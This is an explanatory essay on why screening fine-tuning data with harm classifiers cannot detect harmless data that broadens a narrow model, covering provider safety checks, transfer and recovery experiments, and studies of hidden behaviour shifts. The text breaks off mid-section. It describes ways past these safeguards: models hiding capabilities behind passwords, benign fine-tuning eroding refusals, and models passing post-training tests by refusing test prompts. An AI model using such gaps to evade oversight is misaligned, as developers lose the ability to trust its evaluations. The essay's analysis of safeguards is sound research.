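# Why Screening Fine-Tuning Data Cannot Catch Harmless Data That Broadens a Narrow Model

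## What is a narrow model, and what do fine-tuning services check?

A narrow model is an AI model that is competent in only one domain because its training data came from that domain, though the same architecture and learning algorithm could work for others. Broadening is further training that gives a narrow model useful competence outside its original domain. A developer may treat narrowness as a safety feature, since a model trained on no virology cannot explain it.

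That assurance weakens once customers can train the model further. Several companies sell this as a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer uploads data, the company trains one of its models on it, and the customer uses the result over the internet, usually without receiving the model itself. To keep people from building something dangerous, a company can screen the uploads with a harm classifier, a model that scores content for categories such as violence, hate or weapons information. A textbook on contract law or a file of bacterial genomes should score close to zero in every category, but either might still teach a narrow model a field it did not know.

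### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network computes an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store everything the model has learned. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, when they train the model at length on a large body of data. A language model is pretrained on text, which is cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. According to Microsoft, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on data it had licensed and on publicly available data, such as internet data.

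The training program measures the model's error with a quantity called the loss:

L(w) = −(1/T) Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here w is the model's weights, x_1 to x_T are the tokens of a sequence, and p_w is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After each batch of examples, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. The held-out loss is the same average computed on text outside the training set, and lower is better.

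Fine-tuning repeats this kind of procedure from the pretrained weights, with a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Microsoft describes it as a way to improve performance, add new skills or enhance accuracy, so teaching a model something new is an advertised use of the service. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of adjusting every weight. In its standard form, LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

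### Narrow by construction and narrow by data

Some models cannot work outside their domain because of their architecture. For example, a chess network might take a board of 64 squares as input and have one output in its last layer for each possible move. It cannot take text as input, and it outputs a chess move whatever values its weights have. To make it produce English, an engineer would have to replace the first and last layers, which would arguably make it a different model.

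A model that is narrow because of its training data has no such wall. *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a DNA model of this kind. It is a transformer decoder, the design behind GPT-style chatbots, trained to predict the next piece of a sequence. The training set was 386 billion nucleotides (DNA letters) from eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The team took the sequences from RefSeq, a public reference database, and kept only functional regions centered on genes.

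That training set contains no bacteria, but GENERator's design does not exclude them. Bacterial DNA has the same four letters, and GENERator reads any organism's DNA in six-letter tokens, of which there are 4⁶ = 4,096. Wu and colleagues report that earlier groups trained generative DNA models on human genomes (HyenaDNA), on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria (megaDNA), or on bacterial and viral sequences (Evo), and that these choices of data limited how well the models apply to eukaryotes. Evo 2, a later and far more expensive model, was trained on prokaryotic, eukaryotic and some viral genomes together.

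A narrow model can still be strong in its own domain. In one test, Wu and colleagues gave each model 6,144 nucleotides and had it generate the next 30, for 5,000 sequences from each of six groups of eukaryotes. The three-billion-weight version of GENERator did nearly as well as the seven-billion-weight Evo 2. The test covered only eukaryotes, which are GENERator's specialty, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on bacteria.

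GENERator would be harder to train on English than on bacterial genomes, because it has no token for most of the alphabet. Somebody with access to the weights could give it a new vocabulary. A customer without that access could in principle encode English as nucleotides, since each six-letter token carries 12 bits, or one and a half bytes of text. How well a DNA model would learn from such a file is a separate question. But the two sorts of narrowness are less distinct than they look in the chess example, because one model can be narrow by data with respect to bacterial genomes and partly narrow by construction with respect to prose.

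"Narrow fine-tuning" is a separate idea that means training any model, however broad, on a narrow dataset. *Narrow finetuning is different*, an essay on research methods in AI safety, gives examples such as training on insecure code or on documents that state a false fact, after which researchers examine how the model behaves in general. A broad model can remain broad after this training. Broadening, by contrast, makes a narrow model wider by training it on data from outside its domain.

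The essay also warns that training on a narrow dataset does not directly constrain what the model does elsewhere, so odd behavior can appear there. One of the essay's contributors implanted false facts in models and found that the models sometimes brought them up in only loosely related conversations. Mixing generic data into the training made the facts less prominent. An experiment that fine-tunes GPT-4o on a small, specialized file is therefore weak evidence about a genome model trained on a large, varied one.

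### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and on July 2 it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027.

The choice of models has shrunk too. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists four methods:

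- supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies correct answers (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano);
- direct preference optimization, in which the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt (the same three models);
- vision fine-tuning, which adds images to the inputs (GPT-4o);
- reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts (o4-mini).

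OpenAI's *Deprecations* then set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, along with their fine-tuned versions. That leaves GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o available for fine-tuning in early December 2026, and no model for reinforcement fine-tuning. All three shut down on January 14, 2027, along with every version that customers have made from them.

Microsoft continues to offer fine-tuning on Azure. In spring 2026 it offered the same OpenAI models and GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, and several models with public weights: Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. By May the GPT-5 option had reached "gated" general availability, according to *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*, an index page of Microsoft's developer blog. Microsoft also extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, and expected to be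 the only provider of it from April 2026, although OpenAI still listed GPT-4o for work with images.

These are general-purpose models. OpenAI describes its own as "already pre-trained to perform across a broad range of subjects and tasks". A customer can make such a model better at law, but the model almost certainly has some ability in law already. Both companies therefore designed their checks for models with some ability in nearly every subject. A host that applied the same checks to a genome model would be using them for a purpose they were not designed for.

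### A job from upload to release

The customer starts with a file of examples, one conversation per line, each with a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure both refuse files with fewer than ten examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples, while Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands and caps each file at 512 MB. Azure checks the file's format and size automatically. A file full of specialist material is normal at this stage, since Microsoft lists domain specialization first among the uses of fine-tuning and gives medicine, finance and law as examples.

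The service then scans the contents of the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from when GPT-4o was the most advanced model on offer, gives the fullest account. Azure scores the data for violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. Its content filters grade material in these four categories as safe, low, medium or high. If anything exceeds the set severity, the job fails before training starts, and Azure sends the customer a message naming the categories and doesn't charge for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

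Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft's support forum about a file that had failed Azure's training scan with the notice "violence (70)" and a field for the numbers of the offending lines. Ayala's organization had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but the scan still rejected the file. The offending lines were essential to the classifier that the organization was trying to build. The notice suggests that Azure scores the file line by line and adds up the offenses. A content screen like this can stop a legitimate project because its subject is unpleasant.

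OpenAI has published less about its own scan, and some of the best evidence comes from customers whose files it rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the error message, which says that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to produce outputs that violate them. The scan therefore applies OpenAI's policies, and a file can apparently contain some violations and still pass. The customer had already run the whole dataset through OpenAI's public moderation model at the very strict threshold of 0.001, and nothing was flagged. The customer had also trained GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble. If that account is accurate, the scan involves something more than the public moderation model. It is unclear what else it involves, but the error message mentions only policy violations.

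Training takes minutes to hours on Azure. Microsoft shows the customer the loss and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, for both the training data and a validation file the customer supplies. After each epoch (one full pass through the data), the service saves a checkpoint, which is a working model. Customers can also pause a job partway. When Microsoft introduced this feature in August 2025, it required a safety evaluation before a paused checkpoint could be deployed. Both services accept an already fine-tuned OpenAI model as the starting point for a new job, so a customer with a lot of data can split it across several smaller uploads.

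The finished model must then pass a separate test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes how fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful. When Microsoft introduced GPT-4 fine-tuning, it presented its two checks as extra steps in a service that also had to keep bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends.

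On Azure, the test is a simulated conversation with the new model, scored in the same four categories as the training file. If the model produces harmful content more often than Microsoft accepts, Microsoft refuses to deploy it, tells the customer which categories it failed, and waives the training charge. Microsoft keeps only the result of whether the model can be deployed. The test uses Azure's standard safety metrics. Microsoft says its tools produce these metrics by using one copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the job, to write adversarial prompts and another copy to label the severity of the replies.

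Microsoft still seems to run a check at this point. A Microsoft fine-tuning guide in circulation in October 2026 lists a content-safety block at deployment among common errors. It gives the cause as training data containing a lot of personal information, which belongs to none of the four categories, so the check may have expanded since Microsoft first described it.

OpenAI's test covers more ground. OpenAI assesses the finished model in 13 categories:

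- advice that violates its policies, instructions for illicit acts, and propaganda;
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data, as two separate categories;
- threatening harassment, hate, and hate with threats;
- instructions for self-harm, and expressions of intent to self-harm;
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors;
- violence.

Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and names the category in the job record, so that the customer can correct the data and try again. The illicit-acts category is the closest to a test of dangerous knowledge, because giving useful instructions for an illicit act requires some knowledge of it. But the test covers only the model's answers to the test prompts, so a model that had the same knowledge and refused those prompts would pass.

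Whether a model passes depends partly on the state of the test at the time. A customer in another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, trained GPT-4.1 mini on the harmless task of turning questions about data into plans for analysis, and the model failed. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed before, with the same random seed and settings, and that model failed too. A reply in the thread attributed the failures to a problem that OpenAI had since fixed with an update.

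Once a model passes the checks, the customer sends it prompts through the provider's interface, and the weights normally stay on the provider's machines. However, according to Meta's Llama API guide, customers can download the fine-tuned model from the job page and run it on their own hardware. Meta can no longer monitor or withdraw the model there.

### Does any of this measure breadth?

None of the documented checks measures the range of subjects a model has mastered. Azure's scan rates the severity of harmful content in a file, OpenAI's checks for violations of its usage policies, and the tests after training measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

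The training metrics shown to the customer come closest to a check for broadening. If a genome model's validation loss fell steadily on a file of contract law, the model would be learning at least something about contract law, or about the language of contracts. But neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says it uses these metrics to decide whether to release a model, and they cover only the subject of the data the customer uploaded. Microsoft also offers an optional tool that compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, using the developer's own test data and ready-made measures of quality and safety. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was its Evals platform, which it scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026. The customer chooses the test questions in both tools, and a customer who wanted to broaden a model secretly would have little reason to choose questions that would reveal it.

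According to the published descriptions of Azure's and OpenAI's checks, a model trained only on genomes could gain a working knowledge of contract law through fine-tuning and pass every check, as long as neither the fine-tuning file nor the model's answers contained any of the listed harms.

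## Why does a harm classifier pass data that broadens a model?

A harm classifier measures a property of the data, so even a perfect one would not measure how much the data broadens a model. Broadening is a change in the model, and its size depends on what the model could do before training.

### The score and the change

Take one item x from an uploaded file, such as a single example conversation. The classifier computes a score s(x), usually one number for each category of harm, and the service combines the scores by some rule. For example, it might refuse a dataset D when more than k items score above a threshold t:

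refuse D if (number of x in D with s(x) > t) > k

Services may use other rules, but a rule of this kind takes all its inputs from the file.

Now write C(M) for the competence of a model M, as a list of test scores with one entry per domain (protein chemistry, contract law, French and so on). Let A be the training procedure, including settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning M on D produces a new model, A(M, D), and the training has changed the model's competence by

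ΔC = C(A(M, D)) − C(M)

The model has broadened if an entry outside its original domain rises from useless to useful. The screening rule does not include M or A, which are both in this formula.

A harm classifier gives a page on photosynthesis a score of about zero, whether or not the model being fine-tuned has already been trained on the subject. It gives about the same score to a page of random letters, which can't teach any model anything general. A more accurate classifier would only bring the photosynthesis page's score closer to zero.

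Adding up harm scores over a whole file doesn't help either, because competence often comes from covering a subject, and coverage depends on the whole set of examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model. A learner must see at least one example of each of n concepts before it can generalize, and each example covers one concept at random. The expected number of examples needed is n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about 519 for 100 concepts. If every example had a harm score of zero, the total would still be zero when the learner had seen all 100 concepts and could generalize.

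### The same textbooks, two models

Suppose a customer uploads the same file of school textbooks to fine-tune two models, a general-purpose language model and a protein model. Assume the protein model accepts ordinary text, perhaps because its vocabulary covers every keyboard character. A harm classifier might score the history chapters slightly for violence, and it should score the rest close to zero. It gives the same scores in both jobs because the file is the same.

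The general model gains almost nothing from the data because its pretraining already covered school subjects many times. But the protein model starts with no geography, algebra or English, so it may gain a new domain.

A rule that labels a file "broadens" or "does not broaden" from its contents alone must give both uploads the same label. The correct labels differ, so the rule is wrong about one of them. Even a large language model that read every page carefully would have this problem if it knew nothing about the model being trained.

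The argument is weaker when a service hosts only one model and always trains it the same way, because M and A are then constants and a function of the file could in principle predict the change. But somebody would have to build that function for that particular model and rebuild it for the next one, and a harm classifier is not adjusted to the model in this way.

Donoway and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on the difference. They measure how much a model learns from a dataset by comparing its error on each item just before training on it with its error on new data at the end:

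EDL(D; w₀, A) = Σ [ℓ(w_{i−1}; x_i) − L(w*)], summed over i = 1, …, n

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, w_{i−1} the weights just before the model trains on item i, ℓ the loss on that item, and L(w*) the held-out loss of the finished model. With losses in bits, excess description length (EDL) estimates how many bits of reusable structure the model absorbed. Its definition includes both the starting weights and the training procedure, and Donoway and colleagues point out that changing the procedure alone can change the result.

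In a hypothetical example, the general model and the protein model are each trained on the same textbook of a million characters. If the general model averages 0.80 bits of loss per character on its first pass and ends at 0.78 on unseen textbook pages, it has absorbed about 20,000 bits. If the protein model averages 2.6 and ends at 2.1, it has absorbed about 500,000 bits, or 25 times as much.

Those bits would include more than geography. Models tend to learn a task's format quickly and its substance later, as another of the toy models illustrates, so much of the protein model's early progress would probably be in spelling and common phrases. Donoway and colleagues warn against treating EDL, which measures prediction, as a measure of understanding.

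Experiments support the dependence on the starting model. Donoway and colleagues preview results from a companion paper in which first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, cut the information it needed to learn the same target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Whether a protein model would really learn school subjects is less certain. Two results make it plausible that training on sequences other than text leaves something useful behind:

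- Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave matching pattern puzzles to language models and to the genome model Evo 2, written as text for the former and as DNA letters for Evo 2. Both kinds of model improved in a similar way as the prompt included more worked examples.
- Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained models on data such as music or cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules) before training them on language. These models reached a lower language loss than models that started from random weights.

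However, the lower loss did not consistently improve results on tests of linguistic ability, and extra language data worked better than the non-language data. A protein model's falling loss on textbooks would therefore be weak evidence that it could pass a geography exam. How much text it would need to pass would have to be tested separately.

Testing the model's answers before training and then inspecting the file would help a service in ordinary cases, but it can't guarantee that the service will catch the problem. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still react differently to the same harmless update, because different weights can compute the same function but change differently in training. They built language models with this property on purpose, so their work doesn't show that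 the property is common.

### Adding, exposing and changing

Harmless data can add a capability the model lacked, expose one it already had, or change its behavior without changing its capabilities. Strictly speaking, only adding a capability in a new domain broadens the model, but the three are easy to confuse in a before-and-after comparison.

Exposing a capability takes very little data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations restored this ability without the password, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. On every task except critiquing code, good demonstrations brought the models close to their unlocked performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly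 chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning is meant to close.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) give a possible reason in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They looked inside models trained on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few more training steps on a relevant task could restore a capability that the wrapper had hidden.

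*Bits That Count*, a conference paper that applies the EDL measure to several families of models, reports that exposing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example is enough to expose an ability the model already has.

A low score before fine-tuning may not show that a model is narrow, because a hidden capability and a missing one can produce the same score. A model that fails every question about contract law may lack knowledge of the subject, or it may have that knowledge but not use it in its answers. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmless examples could reveal the difference, and if the model then did well, it was probably never narrow. A model trained only on proteins should have no knowledge of contract law to expose, so the customer would have to supply it.

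### Economics lessons that shifted a model's politics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) gives the best recent evidence that harmless-looking data can change a model's behavior on subjects far from the data's own. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were in dry academic prose, and Claude was told not to mention parties or politicians or use partisan vocabulary. The researchers checked by hand and with keyword filters that the answers stayed on economics. Every dataset in the study passed OpenAI's moderation screening for fine-tuning.

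They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set for four passes and asked each model about subjects such as criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored how far each answer leaned left or right, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's, and a negative number means a move to the right. The team also tried datasets closer to what a business might upload.

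| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace guidance from a diversity-focused consultant | 50 | +0.152 |

Fine-tuning on the economics sets shifted the model's answers by nearly a fifth of the scale on subjects the sets never mentioned. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Pasting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt produced most of the shift on economics but, for the right-leaning set, little of the shift on other subjects. Fine-tuning on that set therefore had a broader effect than showing the model five of its examples.

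The judge was a copy of the model under test, but its scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from three other judges (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). The effect was smaller on an outside benchmark of opinion-survey questions, where the original model scored +0.05, the right-trained one +0.01 and the left-trained one +0.07. It was also weaker in Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model with public weights (−0.04 right-trained, +0.09 left-trained). When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of generic assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half its shift, while the right-trained one kept a significant shift in only two of ten categories.

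The study also included prompts designed to draw out extreme views. The right-trained economics model gave more extreme answers than the original on both hard-right prompts (0.28 against 0.09, where 0 means no extreme content) and hard-left prompts (0.31 against 0.11). Part of the change may therefore be a general loss of caution rather than a shift to the right.

This is only an analogy for broadening, because the economics training changed which views GPT-4.1 expressed and apparently added no capability. The model could already discuss criminal justice from any political angle, and its scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original after the training. But with broadening too, reviewers can find every item acceptable and still miss an effect on subjects that don't appear in the file.

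Behavior and capability can also change together. The model trained on another of the study's datasets, which gave false, pseudoscientific answers about food safety, lost 16.2 points on GSM8K. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, argues that researchers must separate real changes in behavior from loss of capability. It also notes that the measured rate of misbehavior depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, much as ΔC depends on D, M and A.

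A model can pass on a preference through text about something else. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model told to love a certain animal paraphrased text unrelated to that animal. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still change a model's behavior.

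Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public sets of everyday instructions and answers. They gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The model may have partly forgotten its safety training, or learning to be more helpful may have counteracted that training.

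Weaker refusals matter most in a broad model, which may have dangerous knowledge that refusals keep it from revealing. A protein model with no knowledge of explosives has none to reveal if it stops refusing. The more serious risk for such a model is that new training adds that knowledge.

### Is breadth a harm?

Someone could accept the whole argument and still think a harm screen that passes textbooks is working correctly. Knowing French, geography and contract law harms nobody, and companies advertise their models' breadth.

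That is a fair defense of the services that OpenAI and Microsoft run, because their models are already broad and their other safeguards, such as refusals and content filters, are designed for broad models. The defense also works for a company that made its model narrow only to save money. If a small protein model learns some geography, it becomes at worst a poor substitute for chatbots that anyone can use.

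A harm screen is not enough if the developer used the model's narrowness as a reason to leave out other protections. Suppose a company skips refusal training for its protein model and accepts any customer, because the model cannot follow an instruction in English or explain anything outside its field. The company is assuming that the model is incompetent outside proteins and that an incompetent model is no use to a wrongdoer. Fine-tuning on harmless textbooks may make the first assumption false. The company would then have lost its reason for skipping refusal training, even though the screen judged every page correctly and no one has yet done any harm. Its mistake would be treating a pass from the harm screen as evidence that the model was still narrow.

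Breadth might also make the model's original skill easier to misuse. A protein model that understood requests in plain English could be more useful to someone with no training in biology. This is a conjecture, and its importance depends on how much help general models already give with the same work.

How much broadening matters therefore depends on what the developer promised. A working knowledge of contract law breaks a promise that the model can do nothing except analyze proteins, but it doesn't break a promise that the model knows no virology.

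### Can the host stop misuse later?

Another reply is that the host can check requests and answers instead of the training file, because a broadened model does no damage until someone uses it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the team behind the 2023 refusal study, gives this some support. It concludes that detecting harmful training data is not enough and advises policymakers to focus on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risks.

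The reply holds if the host keeps the weights, monitors the model's use, and has filters that work in every domain the model may have learned. A company that hosts general-purpose models can at least attempt this because it designed its filters for general text.

A company that hosts a protein model may be much less prepared. Its filter might compare requested sequences with a list of known toxins, which wouldn't help against a question in English. The company would have little reason to add a language filter unless it knew that the model could now handle language, and a harm screen on the training data doesn't show that. Checks on use therefore depend on someone noticing the broadening by other means.

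Some customers can also get around the filters. Meta lets customers download the finished model, according to its fine-tuning guide. The organization whose file failed Azure's violence scan had permission to modify the filters on its deployed models.

Rephrasing a question can get it past even a good filter, but it doesn't help if the model knows no virology. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests has about a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent and the host doesn't suspend the account first. A developer who relied on the model's narrowness would need to show that the filter is good enough on its own.

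## How much ordinary data does it take to broaden a narrow model?

In published experiments, the amount ranges from about 100,000 tokens to about 100 billion, depending on how much the new subject differs from the old one and what the model should be able to do after training. About 100,000 tokens made a language model better at handling the prose of medical journals. About 100 billion were used to train models from random weights to do contest-level mathematics or programming.

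### What earlier training is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for part of the answer in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They measured how much training on English text helped a model later learn Python.

They trained transformers of many sizes on Python. Some started from random weights, and others had first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books. For each pretrained model, the team worked out how much more Python a model of the same size with random weights would have needed to reach the same held-out loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and it followed a power law:

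D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- k, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

For the step from text to Python, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short book:

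D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

The pretrained model learns as much from its short book as a model with random weights would learn from about 475 such books. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a ratio of roughly 1,000 for the same example from their measured curves, so the formula is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

With these exponents, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only a factor of 1.5, so the benefit per character drops quickly as the file grows. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues read α as a measure of how close the two domains are, with a smaller value meaning closer. When they replaced half of the pretraining text with code in languages other than Python, α fell to 0.096, k rose to 210,000 and β stayed the same. With those constants, the same 300,000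 characters give a D_T of about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much.

Applying this formula to a protein model would require measuring new constants. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the law only to Python, and they doubted that every pair of domains would follow a power law. Their text-trained models were already broad, and the web text they were trained on contained small amounts of Python. The law holds only while the new data are scarce, which they defined as at most a tenth of what the model would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. The law describes loss, which does not directly measure whether a model can write a working program.

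They also found that earlier training sometimes did harm. Models with only a million weights did better on Python datasets of more than 100 million characters when they started from random weights. The researchers called this ossification and thought that better tuning might fix it. If the effect is real, a very small narrow model trained on a lot of new text could end up worse than one trained on that text from scratch.

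### Putting medicine back

A model that has already learned English needs little further training to learn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a classifier to score pages in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for medical content. They removed the highest-scoring pages until a fifth of all tokens were gone, then trained language models of four sizes on the rest. On a test sample, removing that much caught 99% of the medical pages, but more than half of the pages removed were not medical.

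They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, the database of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to recover. A model had recovered when its loss on held-out PubMed articles matched that of a model of the same size trained on every page. None of these articles needs to contain anything a harm classifier would flag.

Glarou and Jaggi compared this page filter with two other treatments. Token filtering blanks out only the medical words and phrases on each page. Their own method, suppression, starts from the page-filtered data. After every 50 pretraining steps, it adds a weight update that makes the model worse at predicting a batch of the most medical pages.

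| Model size (weights) | Medical pages removed | Medical tokens removed | Pages removed and medicine suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a shortish novel. The largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, so it recovered with about 0.0005% of that amount. Suppression raised the amount needed twentyfold, to two million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of pretraining.

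These training runs were very short. Each update used 40,960 tokens, so the page-filtered billion-weight model recovered after two or three updates. The drop from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens in the first column is smaller than a single update, so it is not good evidence of a trend.

The filtered model probably didn't learn medicine in three updates. Removing the medical pages had raised the largest model's PubMed loss by only 0.21, so the gap to close was small. The unfiltered model, which set the target, had learned its medicine from web pages and was not fine-tuned on journal articles. The filtered model could therefore catch up by learning the style of journal articles, such as their headings, hedges and statistical phrases, while still knowing less medicine.

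The paper's medical tests support this reading. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers to questions from four medical benchmarks. For the three smaller model sizes, they report this loss both before fine-tuning and at recovery. The numbers below are each model's loss minus that of the unfiltered model, so zero would mean equal skill.

| Model size | Pages removed: before | Pages removed: at recovery | Suppressed: before | Suppressed: at recovery |
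|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 | 3.91 | 2.84 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 | 4.27 | 2.71 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The page-filtered models got no better at medical questions as they caught up on PubMed. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, a gap of 1.54 means a page-filtered model gave each token of the right answer about a fifth of the probability the unfiltered model gave it. The abrupt fine-tuning may have hidden a small gain, because loss on non-medical questions also rose by about 0.1. Subtracting that rise still leaves the medical scores almost unchanged.

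The suppressed models improved on medical questions, but they started much worse and were still behind the page-filtered ones at recovery. Some of their two million tokens probably went into repairing damage. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training the billion-weight model to 16 million tokens, the suppressed version still had a higher loss on medical questions than the page-filtered one.

So it takes 0.10 million tokens to predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered model does. Matching that model at answering medical questions takes more, and the experiment doesn't settle how much more. Models of this size are weak at such questions with or without medical training data, so Glarou and Jaggi measured loss instead of counting right answers.

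### The same test with single tokens removed

Token filtering comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The paper gives a better picture of what such a model lacks before fine-tuning. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in science and humanities subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a chat version described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

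Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on PubMed until the models' loss matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a treatment after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned one, and a page-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. By that measure, removing tokens was nearly nine times as effective as removing pages. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of only about two at a billion weights.

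The two teams set their page filters differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced missed medical pages against non-medical pages wrongly removed. Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter threshold, and they estimate that a balanced one on their own classifier would have missed 15% of the medical pages. A page filter that misses more medical pages makes token filtering look better by comparison. The teams also used different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors.

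Rathi and Radford report only the loss after fine-tuning, so the doubt about journal style also applies to their 13-fold figure. But they add a reason to think that small amounts of stray data matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on pages that a reviewer would have called English, yet they recall that it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages.

### Teaching software repair to a model from 1930

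Programming is further from a model's training data when that data ends in 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They also trained a second model, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, on modern web pages.

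Talkie is unusual for a narrow model because it covers most subjects that an educated person might have discussed in 1930. It did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks, but its training data should contain no software. The filter for modern text was imperfect, and talkie picked up a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations, so the filter could also have missed a page about computers.

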